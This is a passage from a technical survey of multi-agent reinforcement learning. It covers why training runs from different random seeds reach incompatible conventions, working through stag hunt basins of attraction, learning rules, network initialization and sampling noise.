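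The result also depends on how they chose the tasks. They wanted partners with distinct conventions for a later experiment, so they kept only tasks where single-seed and mixed teams differed significantly. They dropped at least four others: a particle task called Spread and battles of three marines against three, eight marines against eight, and six units against eight. Seeds clearly disagreed in five of at least nine tasks, but those five can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is because they were selected for it.

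A task may have been dropped for reasons other than agreement between seeds. The difference may have been too small to detect with the available runs, or the teams may have learned too little to develop different conventions. Differences in skill can also distort the comparison, as in some of the tasks that Wang and colleagues kept. In the battle of three units against five, teams trained with an algorithm called VDN averaged 9.9 by themselves and 13.7 when mixed with teams trained with another, called QMIX. The score probably rose because the QMIX teams were better players.

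In the later experiment, Wang and colleagues trained adaptive agents with five partner teams, one from each of five algorithms, then tested them with partners from new seeds of the same algorithms. The agents consistently got lower returns with the new partners than with the familiar ones, even when they had a network for modelling their teammates.

### Overcooked and Yokai

The Overcooked results are harder to summarize because Forkel and colleagues plotted the scores of their 48 runs per setting as curves. Cross-play scores approached self-play scores as the coefficient rose, so seeds disagreed more when it was low. They also cite earlier studies in which independent PPO did very poorly across seeds, including *OvercookedV2* by Gessler and colleagues (2025).

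These scores don't show whether two cooks divide the work in incompatible ways or whether a stranger leads a cook into unfamiliar situations, as in Sarkar and colleagues' onion example.

Forkel and colleagues trained 16 runs per entropy coefficient in Yokai. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that agents could no longer learn the game effectively. At any setting where agents played reasonably well, agents from different seeds disagreed to some extent.

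### Simulated drivers that agree

The main counterexample is *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another by self-play on a simulated map. The policy was rewarded for reaching a destination and penalized for collisions and leaving the road. The experiment covered three pairs of cities, with five seeds each.

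For each pair of cities, the study tested all 25 pairings of the five seeds at the training snapshots that best combined success with realistic driving. Success meant reaching the destination within the time limit. At the most successful snapshot for driving in Singapore, the success rate was 94.3% both with drivers from the same seed and with drivers from other seeds. Across all 48 snapshots from the three city pairs, the two rates never differed by more than half a percentage point. Realism scores were just as close.

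Unlike the runs in the other experiments, these five all started from the same imitation policy, so the seed did not change the initial weights of the network that chose the actions. It could still change the initial weights of the network that estimates future rewards, as well as the sampled actions and traffic scenes. Training also penalized the policy for moving too far from its starting point. The researchers attribute the agreement between seeds to the shared starting policy and this penalty, which keep every run close to the same human-like way of driving.

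That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They trained five runs from scratch in Singapore, without the imitation policy, and these reached a self-play success rate of about 99%, but the cross-play tables cover only the runs that started from the imitation policy. If drivers trained from scratch also succeeded when paired with drivers from other seeds, the shared starting point could not be the main reason.

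The map may be another reason. It specifies the direction of traffic, and the simulator places cars and destinations on its lanes, so agents don't have to settle on a side of the road themselves, unlike those in Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid world.

The test may also rarely have required drivers to coordinate. Each scene lasted only nine seconds. Before adaptation, the imitation policy failed in more than half the scenes in a new city, but collisions occurred in only 4% of scenes in Singapore and 11% in Boston. Most failures came from leaving the road or running out of time. If few scenes involved a close encounter, even incompatible drivers might achieve similar success rates.

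Success rates fell when the researchers replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, which don't react to the agent, and this suggests that partners did matter. The researchers attribute the drop to the agent relying on conventions from training, such as other cars making room when it merges. If so, the five seeds agreed because their agents had learned the same conventions, not because they needed none. But the recorded cars would be harder to deal with anyway, since they can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

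### Counting runs when equilibria pay differently

Average scores show how costly it is to mix seeds, but they don't show how many runs reached each equilibrium. Counts are easier to obtain when the equilibria have different payoffs. In Tang and colleagues' stag hunt, the two equilibria pay each hunter 4 and 1. If a fraction $f$ of the runs reach the stag equilibrium and the rest end with hares, the average self-play score per hunter is

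$$4f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 3f.$$

An average of 1.3 over ten runs would therefore mean one stag run and nine hare runs. The split also depended on the payoffs, with stag runs becoming rarer as the penalty grew.

When conventions yield the same reward, researchers have to count them from behaviour, as Teiletche and colleagues did for their four landmarks. In that task the seeds spread over all the options, whereas in the stag hunt most of them ended in the worse equilibrium, hunting hare. Seeds can thus agree because they reached the same worse equilibrium, and if all of them hunted hare, there would be no gap between self-play and cross-play.

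When self-play scores vary across seeds in larger tasks, some seeds may have reached a worse equilibrium, or they may not have finished learning. In self-play, QMIX teams averaged 23.3 ± 8.8 (95% confidence interval) in predator-prey and 19.9 ± 0.03 in the battle of ten marines against eleven. The predator-prey seeds clearly differed in performance, but telling the two explanations apart would require freezing one agent and training its partner further.

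### What might explain the pattern

The most obvious explanation for why seeds disagree in some games and not others is how much coordination each game needs. If an agent's best action is the same whatever its partner does, it should lose nothing when paired with a partner it did not train with. Lanctot and colleagues presume that this explains the tiny losses in gathering and pathfinding. However, their games also differ in rewards and maps, and no experiment varied the need for coordination while keeping the rest of the game fixed. Pathfinding does show that a shared reward is not enough to cause disagreement, since both agents had to arrive before either was rewarded, yet they could find their way independently.

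Hidden information doesn't seem to be necessary for seeds to disagree. On the smallest laser tag map, agents could see almost everything and still lost a third of their score, and in the lever game the only thing a player doesn't know is which lever the other will choose. More hidden information may make disagreement worse, since the laser tag losses grew as agents saw a smaller part of the map. But the maps also got larger, which could have contributed to the losses by giving each agent more places to go.

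Giving agents a memory of past observations may help seeds agree in games with hidden information. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that networks without a memory needed a much higher entropy coefficient before their seeds became compatible. They suggest that these agents, which see only the latest observation, need very specialized conventions to share information. The comparison suggests that network design matters, but memory may not explain the whole effect, because the two designs also differed in their layers and in how they estimated future rewards.

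The number of players has no consistent effect across games. In Hanabi, cross-play scores fell sharply as teams grew. In StarCraft, scores dropped less for the larger team, although these results come from mixing different algorithms and not just different seeds. QMIX teams scored 17.9 in self-play and an average of 11.1 with the other algorithms when five marines fought six, compared with 19.9 and 18.3 when ten fought eleven. Each Hanabi player came from a separate run, while a mixed StarCraft team combined members of only two teams, whatever its size, so the number of separately trained groups that must agree may matter more than the number of players.

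For arbitrary signals, the evidence is better because Hu and colleagues changed the training method and kept the game, network designs and number of seeds the same. Shuffling the colours, as Other-Play does, raised SAD's average cross-play score by 12.8 points, about 60% of the original 21.5-point gap. Private colour meanings therefore probably caused much of the disagreement, though shuffling may also have helped by exposing agents to more varied play. The auxiliary task raised the score by 15.1 points without any shuffling. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they actually knew about the cards, but did not test that explanation separately.

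The driving result suggests that runs may also agree because they start from the same policy. None of these experiments tested this directly, which would mean training agents on the same game from both shared and separate starting policies and comparing the cross-play scores. In games small enough to analyse mathematically, researchers can work out which starting policies lead to which equilibrium.

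## Working out which starting policies lead to which equilibrium

When two players each have two actions, each player's policy is a single number, the probability of choosing the first action. A joint policy is a point in a square, and training moves that point until it settles at an equilibrium. For a few such games, the learning equations have exact solutions, so one can predict where every starting point will end up.

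The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting joint policies from which a given learning rule reaches it. The basin boundary is the curve that separates one basin from another (with more players or actions, it is a surface). Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, put this in symbols. Let $\phi_t(s)$ be the joint policy after training for time $t$ from the start $s$. The basin of equilibrium $e_k$ is

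$$B_k = \{\, s : \lim_{t\to\infty} \phi_t(s) = e_k \,\}.$$

If the updates contain no noise, the start alone determines where training ends. The probability that a new run reaches equilibrium $k$ is then the probability that it starts in the basin of $k$:

$$p_k = \Pr(s \in B_k).$$

These probabilities make up the outcome distribution. Panageas and Piliouras usually assume that every starting policy is equally likely, so $p_k$ is the share of the space that the basin fills, but they note that any other starting distribution could be used instead. With noisy updates, the same start can lead to different equilibria. If $q_k(s)$ is the probability that training from $s$ ends at $k$, then $p_k$ is the average of $q_k(s)$ over the starting distribution.

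### A stag hunt worked in full

In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. A lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does. The first and second hunters choose stag with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The first hunter expects $4y$ from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better when $y$ is above 3/4.

The learning rule here is the replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary game theory. An action's probability grows in proportion to its current value and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's average. The first hunter's average payoff is $4xy + 3(1-x)$, and subtracting it from $4y$ leaves $(1-x)(4y-3)$. The equations are therefore

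$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-3), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(4x-3),$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time.

The equilibria in which both hunt stag, $(1,1)$, and both hunt hare, $(0,0)$, are stable. The point $(3/4, 3/4)$, where both hunters are indifferent, is also a fixed point, but it is unstable. For small deviations $u = x - 3/4$ and $v = y - 3/4$ from it, $\dot u \approx \tfrac34 v$ and $\dot v \approx \tfrac34 u$ to first order, so the sum $u+v$ grows exponentially while the difference $u-v$ decays. If both hunters become slightly more likely to hunt stag, each then does better by hunting stag more often.

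If both hunters start above 3/4, they end up hunting the stag, and if both start below it, they end up hunting hares. The remaining starts have one hunter above 3/4 and the other below. The hesitant hunter then moves towards the stag and the keen one towards the hare, and whichever crosses 3/4 first decides the outcome. To find the boundary between the two cases, divide one equation by the other and collect the terms in $x$ and $y$:

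$$\frac{4x-3}{x(1-x)}\,dx = \frac{4y-3}{y(1-y)}\,dy.$$

The left-hand fraction equals $\frac{1}{1-x} - \frac{3}{x}$, and the right-hand one has the same form. Integrating both sides shows that the ratio

$$\frac{x^3(1-x)}{y^3(1-y)}$$

stays constant throughout training. Starts on the boundary lead to neither equilibrium but to the unstable point, where $x = y$ and the ratio is 1. The boundary must therefore satisfy

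$$x^3(1-x) = y^3(1-y), \qquad x \neq y \text{ except at } (3/4, 3/4).$$

The condition $x \neq y$ excludes the diagonal, which also satisfies the equation but contains the paths that lead away from the unstable point.

If one hunter starts at 0.5, the other must start above 0.92 for the pair to end up hunting the stag. If one starts at 0.9, the threshold for the other drops to 0.54.

The area below this curve is the share of uniformly random starts that end with hares. Cancelling the factor $x-y$ from the boundary equation gives $x^2+xy+y^2 = (x+y)(x^2+y^2)$. Setting $y = mx$ then gives $x$ as a function of the slope $m$, and the area is

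$$\frac12\int_0^\infty \left[\frac{1+m+m^2}{(1+m)(1+m^2)}\right]^2 dm = \frac14 + \frac{3\pi}{16} \approx 0.839.$$

To check the area numerically, one can solve for the boundary's height at $x = 0.05, 0.15, \dots, 0.95$. The ten heights average 0.842, within half a percentage point of the exact area. About 84% of uniformly random starts therefore lead to hares and 16% to the stag, so two independent runs reach the same equilibrium with probability $0.839^2 + 0.161^2 \approx 0.73$.

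Most starting points in the square lead to hunting hares, even though the stag gives a higher reward, because learning depends on the difference in reward between actions. A hunter earns 1 point more by choosing the stag if the partner also hunts it, but 3 points more by choosing hares if the partner hunts hares. The hunters would learn in exactly the same way if the game gave them 1 point each for catching the stag together, 3 each for both hunting hares, and nothing otherwise.

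The 84% figure also depends on the starting distribution. If both probabilities always start between 0.4 and 0.6, every run ends with hares. If a single policy plays both roles, so that $x = y$, the boundary shrinks to the point 3/4 and 75% of uniform starts lead to hares.

### Basin volumes in potential games

Panageas and Piliouras applied the same method to a stag hunt with different payoffs and found that the safer equilibrium attracts $\frac{1}{27}(9+2\sqrt3\pi)$, or about 73.6%, of uniform starts. Moving the unstable point from 3/4 to 2/3 in the calculation above gives the same number. Game theorists already knew that the safer equilibrium in such games has the larger basin, so its share had to be at least half, but that result did not give the exact share.

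Panageas and Piliouras analyse two families of potential games, in which a single function of the joint policy tracks every player's incentive to change. In one, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, whose cost rises linearly with the number of users. In the other, players in a network play coordination games with their neighbours. They prove for both families that the replicator dynamics always settles at a single point and that the basins of unstable points have zero volume, so a randomly started run almost never ends at an unstable point.

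They also found that some of these networks have quantities that stay constant during training, like the ratio in the stag hunt. A star-shaped network, where each outer player is connected only to the central one, has enough of these quantities to predict where any starting policies will lead without simulating the training.

They then weight each equilibrium by the volume of its basin and compare the expected outcome with the best one. In one coordination game with a payoff parameter $w$, the best outcome is only 1.15 to 1.21 times as good as the expected one, although the worst equilibrium falls short of the best by a factor that grows in proportion to $w$. Bad equilibria can therefore matter little if few starts lead to them. In the stag hunt above, however, most starts lead to the hare equilibrium, so each hunter's expected payoff is $4(0.161) + 3(0.839) = 3.16$, much closer to the hare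 payoff of 3 than to the stag payoff of 4.

### Changing the learning rule moves the boundary

Neural-network policies usually give each action a score, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts the logits in the direction that most increases the expected payoff. For games like this one, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the gradient for each logit as the action's probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. With two actions and a separate policy for each hunter, the equations become

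$$\dot x = 2x^2(1-x)^2(4y-3), \qquad \dot y = 2y^2(1-y)^2(4x-3).$$

The equilibria and the unstable point are the same as before, but the factor $x(1-x)$ is now squared. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduces a software library for research on games, explains that this is because policy-gradient updates, unlike replicator-type updates, are weighted by the policy. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) removes this weighting with a one-line change to the policy-gradient algorithm, which extends the replicator dynamics to neural networks.

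Separating the variables again gives the new boundary, $F(x) = F(y)$ with $x \neq y$ away from the unstable point, where

$$F(x) = \frac{3}{x} + \frac{1}{1-x} + 2\ln\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

Starting from $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.9$, the pair ends up hunting hares under the replicator dynamics but hunting the stag under the softmax gradient. With the softmax gradient, a policy close to certainty changes very slowly. The second hunter, at 0.9, is therefore slow to give up on the stag, which gives the undecided first hunter time to shift toward it.

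Two more rules give different basins. The first is gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves, without a softmax and stopping at 0 and 1, which has the straight line $x + y = 3/2$ as its boundary. The second is best-response dynamics, in which each hunter's policy moves steadily towards whichever action is currently better.

| Learning rule | If one hunter starts at 0.5, the other needs for stag | Share of uniform starts reaching hare |
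|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | more than 0.885 | about 80% |
| Replicator dynamics | more than 0.920 | 83.9% |
| Gradient on the probabilities | no start is high enough | 87.5% |
| Best-response dynamics | no start is high enough | 91.7% |

A basin therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule, though the game limits how much the learning rule can change. As long as each hunter shifts towards the action with the higher current payoff, starts with both hunters below 3/4 lead to hares and starts with both above 3/4 lead to the stag. The share of starts that lead to hares must then lie between $9/16$ and $15/16$, and the learning rule determines where in that range it falls.

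Tang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for gradient ascent on the probabilities. Let $\epsilon$ be the advantage of the stag when the partner hunts the stag, divided by the advantage of the hare when the partner hunts hares. For $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the probability of reaching the stag equilibrium from a uniform start is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 + 2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}.$$

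Here $\epsilon = 1/3$ and the bound is $7/16$, which is exactly the area of the starts with at least one hunter at 3/4 or above. The true share under that rule is $1/8$, so the bound is loose in this game. It is more informative when a lone stag hunter risks a large loss. In Tang and colleagues' version, which has a penalty of 100, the bound limits the stag share to about 2%.

Two rules can differ much more than they do in the stag hunt. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives examples where an equilibrium's basins under the replicator and best-response dynamics overlap by an arbitrarily small amount, and others where they coincide exactly.

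### Two equally good conventions

Now suppose that two players each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of choosing left, the replicator equations are

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

The same steps as before give $x(1-x) = y(1-y)$, which is true when $x = y$ or when $x + y = 1$. The boundary is the line $x + y = 1$, which divides the square in half and passes through the uniform policy, where both players choose left half the time.

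All four learning rules in the table have this boundary because the game is symmetric. Swapping the two players and also swapping the names of the actions leaves the game and every point on the line $x+y=1$ unchanged. If a noise-free rule treats both players alike and both actions alike, training that starts on this line therefore stays on it and never reaches either convention.

In this game, a small difference between starting policies can change which equilibrium training reaches. The start $(0.52, 0.49)$ leads to left and $(0.50, 0.49)$ leads to right, whereas both lead to hares in the stag hunt. Runs that start close to the uniform policy would therefore all reach hares in the stag hunt but split about evenly between left and right in this game. How close a network's first policy is to uniform depends on how the program draws its initial weights.

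The lever game has the same structure in more dimensions. The nine levers with a reward of 1.0 are interchangeable, so their basins have equal volume and all meet at the uniform policy. Training from that policy immediately lowers the probability of choosing the 0.9 lever, because its expected reward against a uniform partner is 0.09, compared with 0.1 for each of the others.

Starts near the boundary are also the most sensitive to noise. Close to the uniform policy, $x + y - 1$ grows in proportion to $e^{t/2}$, so a start ten times closer to the boundary needs about 4.6 more units of time to reach the same distance from it. During that time, sampling noise from just a few samples can push the run across the boundary.

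### Enlarging the basin of a chosen equilibrium

If the learning rule shapes the basins, researchers can try to design a rule that enlarges the preferred equilibrium's basin. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies Meta-MAPG, an existing algorithm that looks several updates ahead. Meta-MAPG adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' updates.

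To compare algorithms, they first use an outside criterion, such as the highest payoff, to choose a set of target equilibria. Around each target is a ball of policies from which ordinary policy gradient provably converges to it. Let $U$ be the union of these balls and $s_T$ the joint policy that a run has reached after $T$ updates. An algorithm's basin-entry probability is the chance that this policy lies inside one of the balls:

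$$\Pr(s_T \in U).$$

This quantity is stricter than the outcome probability $p_k$ because a run must arrive within a fixed number of updates, and the balls may be smaller than the full basins. In the experiments, Shcherbinin and colleagues used a simpler test, counting a run as cooperative if it passed a success threshold.

In one paper, agents trained on a stag hunt from every point of a 21 by 21 grid of starting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the 441 starts and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. At 72 grid points, Meta-MAPG mostly reached cooperation and ordinary policy gradient mostly didn't, while no point showed the reverse. These 72 points lay along the boundary between starts that lead to cooperation and starts that don't, where a slight change in the direction of the first updates can change which equilibrium a run reaches. The paper doesn't give the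 payoffs for its stag hunt, so the 27.0% can't be compared with the shares calculated above.

In a second test with 100 seeds, they separated the two corrections:

| Updates | Stag hunt, cooperative runs | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
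| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The peer-learning correction accounts for nearly all of the gain in both games. Ordinary policy gradient still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starts when its learning rate was raised so that its updates matched the size of Meta-MAPG's early ones, so larger updates do not explain the gain.

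In theory, the peer-learning correction can pull the agents slightly away from an equilibrium, because it need not vanish there. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest phasing it out once a run has entered the right basin. This made little difference in the stag hunt, where 42.5% of 80 runs cooperated when the correction was phased out and 41.25% when it was kept on.

Results with neural networks were much weaker. The researchers trained 25 seeds per method on five tasks, and only one task showed a possible difference between methods. This was an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone. The version with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77, against 3.10 for independent PPO. But almost all of that 4.77 came from a single seed with a return of 117, and the median was zero for every method. Four independent PPO runs learned the task to some degree.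 With so many runs at zero, the experiment measures how often agents learn to make soup more than which convention they choose. On the other four tasks the methods performed alike, and in two of these every run failed or ended in defection.

### When initial value estimates decide

Some agents estimate the long-run return of each action, called its Q-value, instead of adjusting probabilities. They usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Two such agents can start with the same behaviour but differ in how strongly their estimates favour it. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this difference determines which equilibrium the agents reach in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

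The agents remember only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. Over a wide range of payoffs and discount factors, the game has two equilibria. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both play grim trigger, which here means cooperating if both cooperated last time and defecting otherwise. The agents also take random actions at a fixed rate, so they can return to cooperation by accident after a defection.

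Training proceeds in batches. During a batch, each agent keeps its behaviour fixed and learns the Q-values that are correct against its partner's current behaviour. It then moves the Q-values it uses to choose actions a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the learned ones. With $\alpha = 1$, it adopts the learned values completely.

Suppose one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each strategy is the best response to itself, so each agent moves towards the other's strategy. They settle on grim trigger if the defector switches first, and on defection if the other agent does.

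For small $\alpha$, the initial values determine which agent switches first. After mutual cooperation, let the defector's estimates favour defection by $a$, while its targets favour cooperation by $t_1$. Let the other agent's estimates favour cooperation by $b$, while its targets favour defection by $t_2$. Each agent's preference decays exponentially towards its target. With time measured in units of $1/\alpha$ batches, the preferences reach zero at times $\ln(1 + a/t_1)$ and $\ln(1 + b/t_2)$. The pair therefore ends up with grim trigger if

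$$\frac{a}{t_1} < \frac{b}{t_2}.$$

The basin boundary is the line where the two ratios are equal. If $t_1 \le t_2$ and all initial preferences are equally likely, the probability of grim trigger from this starting pair is $t_1/(2t_2)$. Martucci and colleagues use this formula even though they draw the Q-values uniformly, which makes small preferences more common than large ones. Accounting for this changes the probability by at most about 0.04.

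When the step size $\alpha$ is 1, exactly $1/4$ of runs end in grim trigger, averaged over all the agents' possible starting strategies. For smaller $\alpha$, Martucci and colleagues prove only that this share lies between $1/16$ and $3/4$. In their simulations, with 2,000 runs per setting, lowering $\alpha$ raised the share in some settings, once by nearly 150%. Depending on the payoffs, smaller steps can also favour defection.

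The setting $\alpha$ doesn't change the equilibria or either agent's best responses, so an analysis of the game alone would miss its effect. Both the exact formulas and the simulations assume perfect estimates from infinitely long batches, so the effect of estimation errors remains open.

### What local theorems and small pictures leave open

Proofs that multi-agent policy gradient converges usually apply close to an equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues build on one such theorem, by Giannou and colleagues (2022). It shows that policy gradient converges to an equilibrium that satisfies a stability condition if training starts close enough to that equilibrium and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem does not establish where training goes from other starting policies, or how likely a run is to start close enough.

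With gradient ascent on the probabilities in the worked stag hunt, the largest ball around the stag equilibrium on which the stability condition holds covers about 9.8% of the square, while the whole basin covers 12.5%. One can calculate both numbers in this game, but for a large network even the radius of the ball is generally unknown.

Noise that never fades can make the starting point irrelevant. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) builds on rules in which players keep making occasional mistakes. In one such rule, log-linear learning, a randomly chosen player picks a new action with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{-\text{payoff}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate of mistakes. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ favour actions with higher payoffs more strongly.

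In the worked stag hunt, this process spends time at hare–hare, stag–stag and each of the two mismatched outcomes in the ratio $\varepsilon^{-3} : \varepsilon^{-1} : 1 : 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it spends about 99% of its time at hare–hare, wherever it starts. Zhang and colleagues show how to extend such rules to games with many states, including rules that favour the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But these are long-run results. When mistakes are rare, a run can stay in its first equilibrium for longer than training lasts, so the basins still describe what a researcher observes.

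Pictures like those of the stag hunt don't apply directly to large networks. The space of weights has thousands or millions of dimensions, and many settings of the weights produce the same policy. Two runs with the same policy may still learn differently, because changing one weight alters the policy in many situations at once, and these effects differ between networks. Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate future rewards, and its initial errors can affect the outcome much as the initial Q-values do in Martucci and colleagues' game.

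The learning rule is more complicated too. PPO limits the size of each policy change, its optimizer adapts the step size for each weight, and a high enough entropy coefficient can remove the separate conventions. No known conserved quantity describes the boundary for such a system. Shcherbinin and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry visible in a two-action game is hidden in a neural one. Researchers can still estimate $q_k(s)$ for a particular set of initial weights by training from it repeatedly with different random samples, but each estimate applies only to those weights.

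## How network initialization sets the starting point, and what else the seed decides

In a two-action game, a researcher can choose the starting probabilities directly. A neural network's starting probabilities come from its random weights and depend most on how large the last layer's weights are. The seed also determines which actions and experience agents sample during training, which can matter as much as the starting point.

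### From random weights to the first policy

The layers before the last one turn an observation into a list of numbers $h$, called features. The last layer computes a logit for each action as a weighted sum of the features, $z_a = w_a \cdot h$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Equal logits give a uniform policy. The further apart the logits are, the more the untrained agent favours some actions.

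Two schemes for drawing the weights are common. Orthogonal initialization makes the vectors $w_a$ perpendicular to one another, all with the same length $g$, which the programmer chooses. Xavier initialization draws each weight independently, with variance 2 divided by the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. If a typical feature has size $r$, orthogonal weights give the logits a standard deviation of about $g \times r$. Xavier weights give about $1.4 \times r$ for a layer with 512 features and the 20 actions of two-player Hanabi.

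The choice of scheme therefore matters less than the scale. Orthogonal weights with $g = 1$ start the policy about as far from uniform as Xavier weights do, while $g = 0.01$, a common choice for the last policy layer in PPO code, starts it about a hundred times closer. Switching between the two schemes did not change cross-play in Wolski and colleagues' test of Other-Play. Published descriptions often omit the scale. For example, Forkel and colleagues list orthogonal initialization but do not give its scale for the last layer.

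The table shows typical starting probabilities when the logits have a standard deviation (their spread) of 0.1 or 1.

| Logit spread | Favoured action out of two | Most likely action out of ten | Least likely action out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 1.5% |

The features can also grow too large. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) studied single agents that control simulated robots from images. In a walking task, the networks' outputs were at first so large that nearly every action sat at its limit, where the gradient almost vanishes. Most runs recovered, but some never learned. One remedy was to fix the length of $h$ before the last layer. Combined with other changes, this reduced the standard deviation of scores by more than a factor of three on average across 21 tasks.

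### Where a near-uniform start leads

In the worked stag hunt, two hunters who start near uniform are far from the boundary. At the nearest point on it, each hunter hunts the stag with probability 3/4. With a logit spread of 0.1 and a separate network for each hunter, that point is 11 standard deviations away, so in practice every seed leads to hares. With a spread of 1, about 15% of runs reach the stag under the softmax gradient. A small last layer can therefore make every seed lead to the worse equilibrium.

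In the left-right game, the boundary between the two conventions passes through the uniform policy, so even a tiny initial lean can decide which convention a run reaches. As a result, half the runs end on each side whether the spread is 0.1 or 1.

Sharing a network changes which starting points are possible. Forkel and colleagues use the same weights for all players in Hanabi and for both cooks in Overcooked. Two players with shared weights and the same observation start with identical probabilities, so one can't favour left while the other favours right. In the stag hunt, sharing raises the share of runs that reach the stag from about 15% to 22% when the spread is 1, because a hunter who strongly favours the stag always has a partner who does too.

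Pretrained agents can start far from a uniform choice of actions. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 language-model agents searched a grid. Without an instruction to randomize, they chose the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, even though starting in the same place left them less to learn from their neighbours. The experiment involved prompting and no training, but it shows that chance may have little effect on the first move of agents built on the same model.

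### Initial value estimates

The critic, a second network that many programs train to predict future rewards, also starts from random weights. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, so an untrained critic's errors may push the first updates towards one of two equally good conventions.

Forkel and colleagues point out that such errors can break symmetry. They varied $\lambda$, which determines how much the updates rely on observed rewards (near 1) or on the critic (near 0). With an entropy coefficient of 0.05, two-player Hanabi agents averaged 24.48 in cross-play at $\lambda = 0.9$, 16.18 at 0.8 and 7.94 at 0.5, while their self-play scores stayed close to 24.5. At $\lambda = 0$, the cross-play average rose to 20.09, although the agents were weaker, averaging 22.45 in self-play.

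These averages are very uncertain because they come from only four runs per setting. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.9$, this experiment gave a cross-play score of 22.78, compared with 15.45 in the paper's main results for the same listed settings. The experiment also doesn't separate the critic's initial errors from those it makes later in training. That would require several runs that start with the same policy weights and differ only in the critic's weights.

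### Architecture as a bias towards some conventions

A network's design influences which conventions it can represent and which it learns first. Suppose a network for the lever game computes each lever's logit by applying the same weights to that lever's payoff. The nine levers that pay 1.0 then always get the same logit, so no seed can make the network prefer one of them. In self-play, either both players end up choosing the 0.9 lever, or they spread their choices over the other nine and earn 0.11 on average.

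The initial policy determines which of these happens. The 0.9 lever is the better choice if a partner picks it more than $1/0.9$ times as often as each of the others, which requires a logit advantage of more than $\ln(10/9) \approx 0.105$. An untrained network with a logit spread of 0.1 gives the lever that advantage in about 23% of runs. The design removes the nine incompatible conventions, but the seed still determines whether the outcome is good or poor.

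A network's memory also affects which conventions agents learn. In Hanabi, a hint can imply more than it states. A recurrent network can remember that implication for several turns, but a feedforward network sees only the current observation, so it has to act on the implication at once or lose it. This makes it easier for a feedforward network to learn codes in which each hint triggers an immediate move. Many such codes work equally well, which may be why Forkel and colleagues' feedforward agents needed more entropy before different seeds produced the same conventions, though memory was not the only difference between the designs.

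Two recurrent designs can also differ in cross-play. In five-player Hanabi with an entropy coefficient of 0.08, the standard recurrent network scored 23.32 in self-play and 21.27 in cross-play. A version that processes public and private information in separate streams scored 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play. Both results come from only five runs, but they suggest that how a network's inputs are arranged can matter even when all the agents have memory.

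Networks also reuse the same weights in different situations, so learning in one situation can interfere with learning in another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed a single agent facing two situations that require different actions. The situations shared a parameter, so improving the response to one could worsen the response to the other. When the agent initially performed poorly in both, it was more likely than not to begin in a region where only one response improved. Using separate networks for the two situations avoided the problem.

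Nearly all initial weights in that task eventually lead to the same solution, so they mainly affect the order and speed of learning. In a team, the order could have a lasting effect, because partners adapt to whichever response an agent learns first. This is an inference from the mechanism, as Schaul and colleagues did not study teams.

### When sampling can override the weights

We can work out how much the initial weights matter in the left-right game. Suppose each player has its own policy and trains it with a plain policy gradient, using step size $\eta$ and $B$ games per update. Let $D$ be the sum of the two players' logit advantages for left. The boundary is at $D = 0$.

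Near the uniform policy, $D$ grows on average by a factor of $1 + \eta/4$ per update, while the randomness of the sampled games adds noise with variance $2\eta^2/B$. Early noise matters most because all later updates amplify it. Adding up the noise from every update has the same effect on the outcome as shifting the starting value of $D$ by a random amount with variance $4\eta/B$. If the initial logits have a spread of $\sigma$, the starting value itself has variance $4\sigma^2$. The fraction of the combined variance that comes from the weights is therefore

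$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \eta/B}.$$

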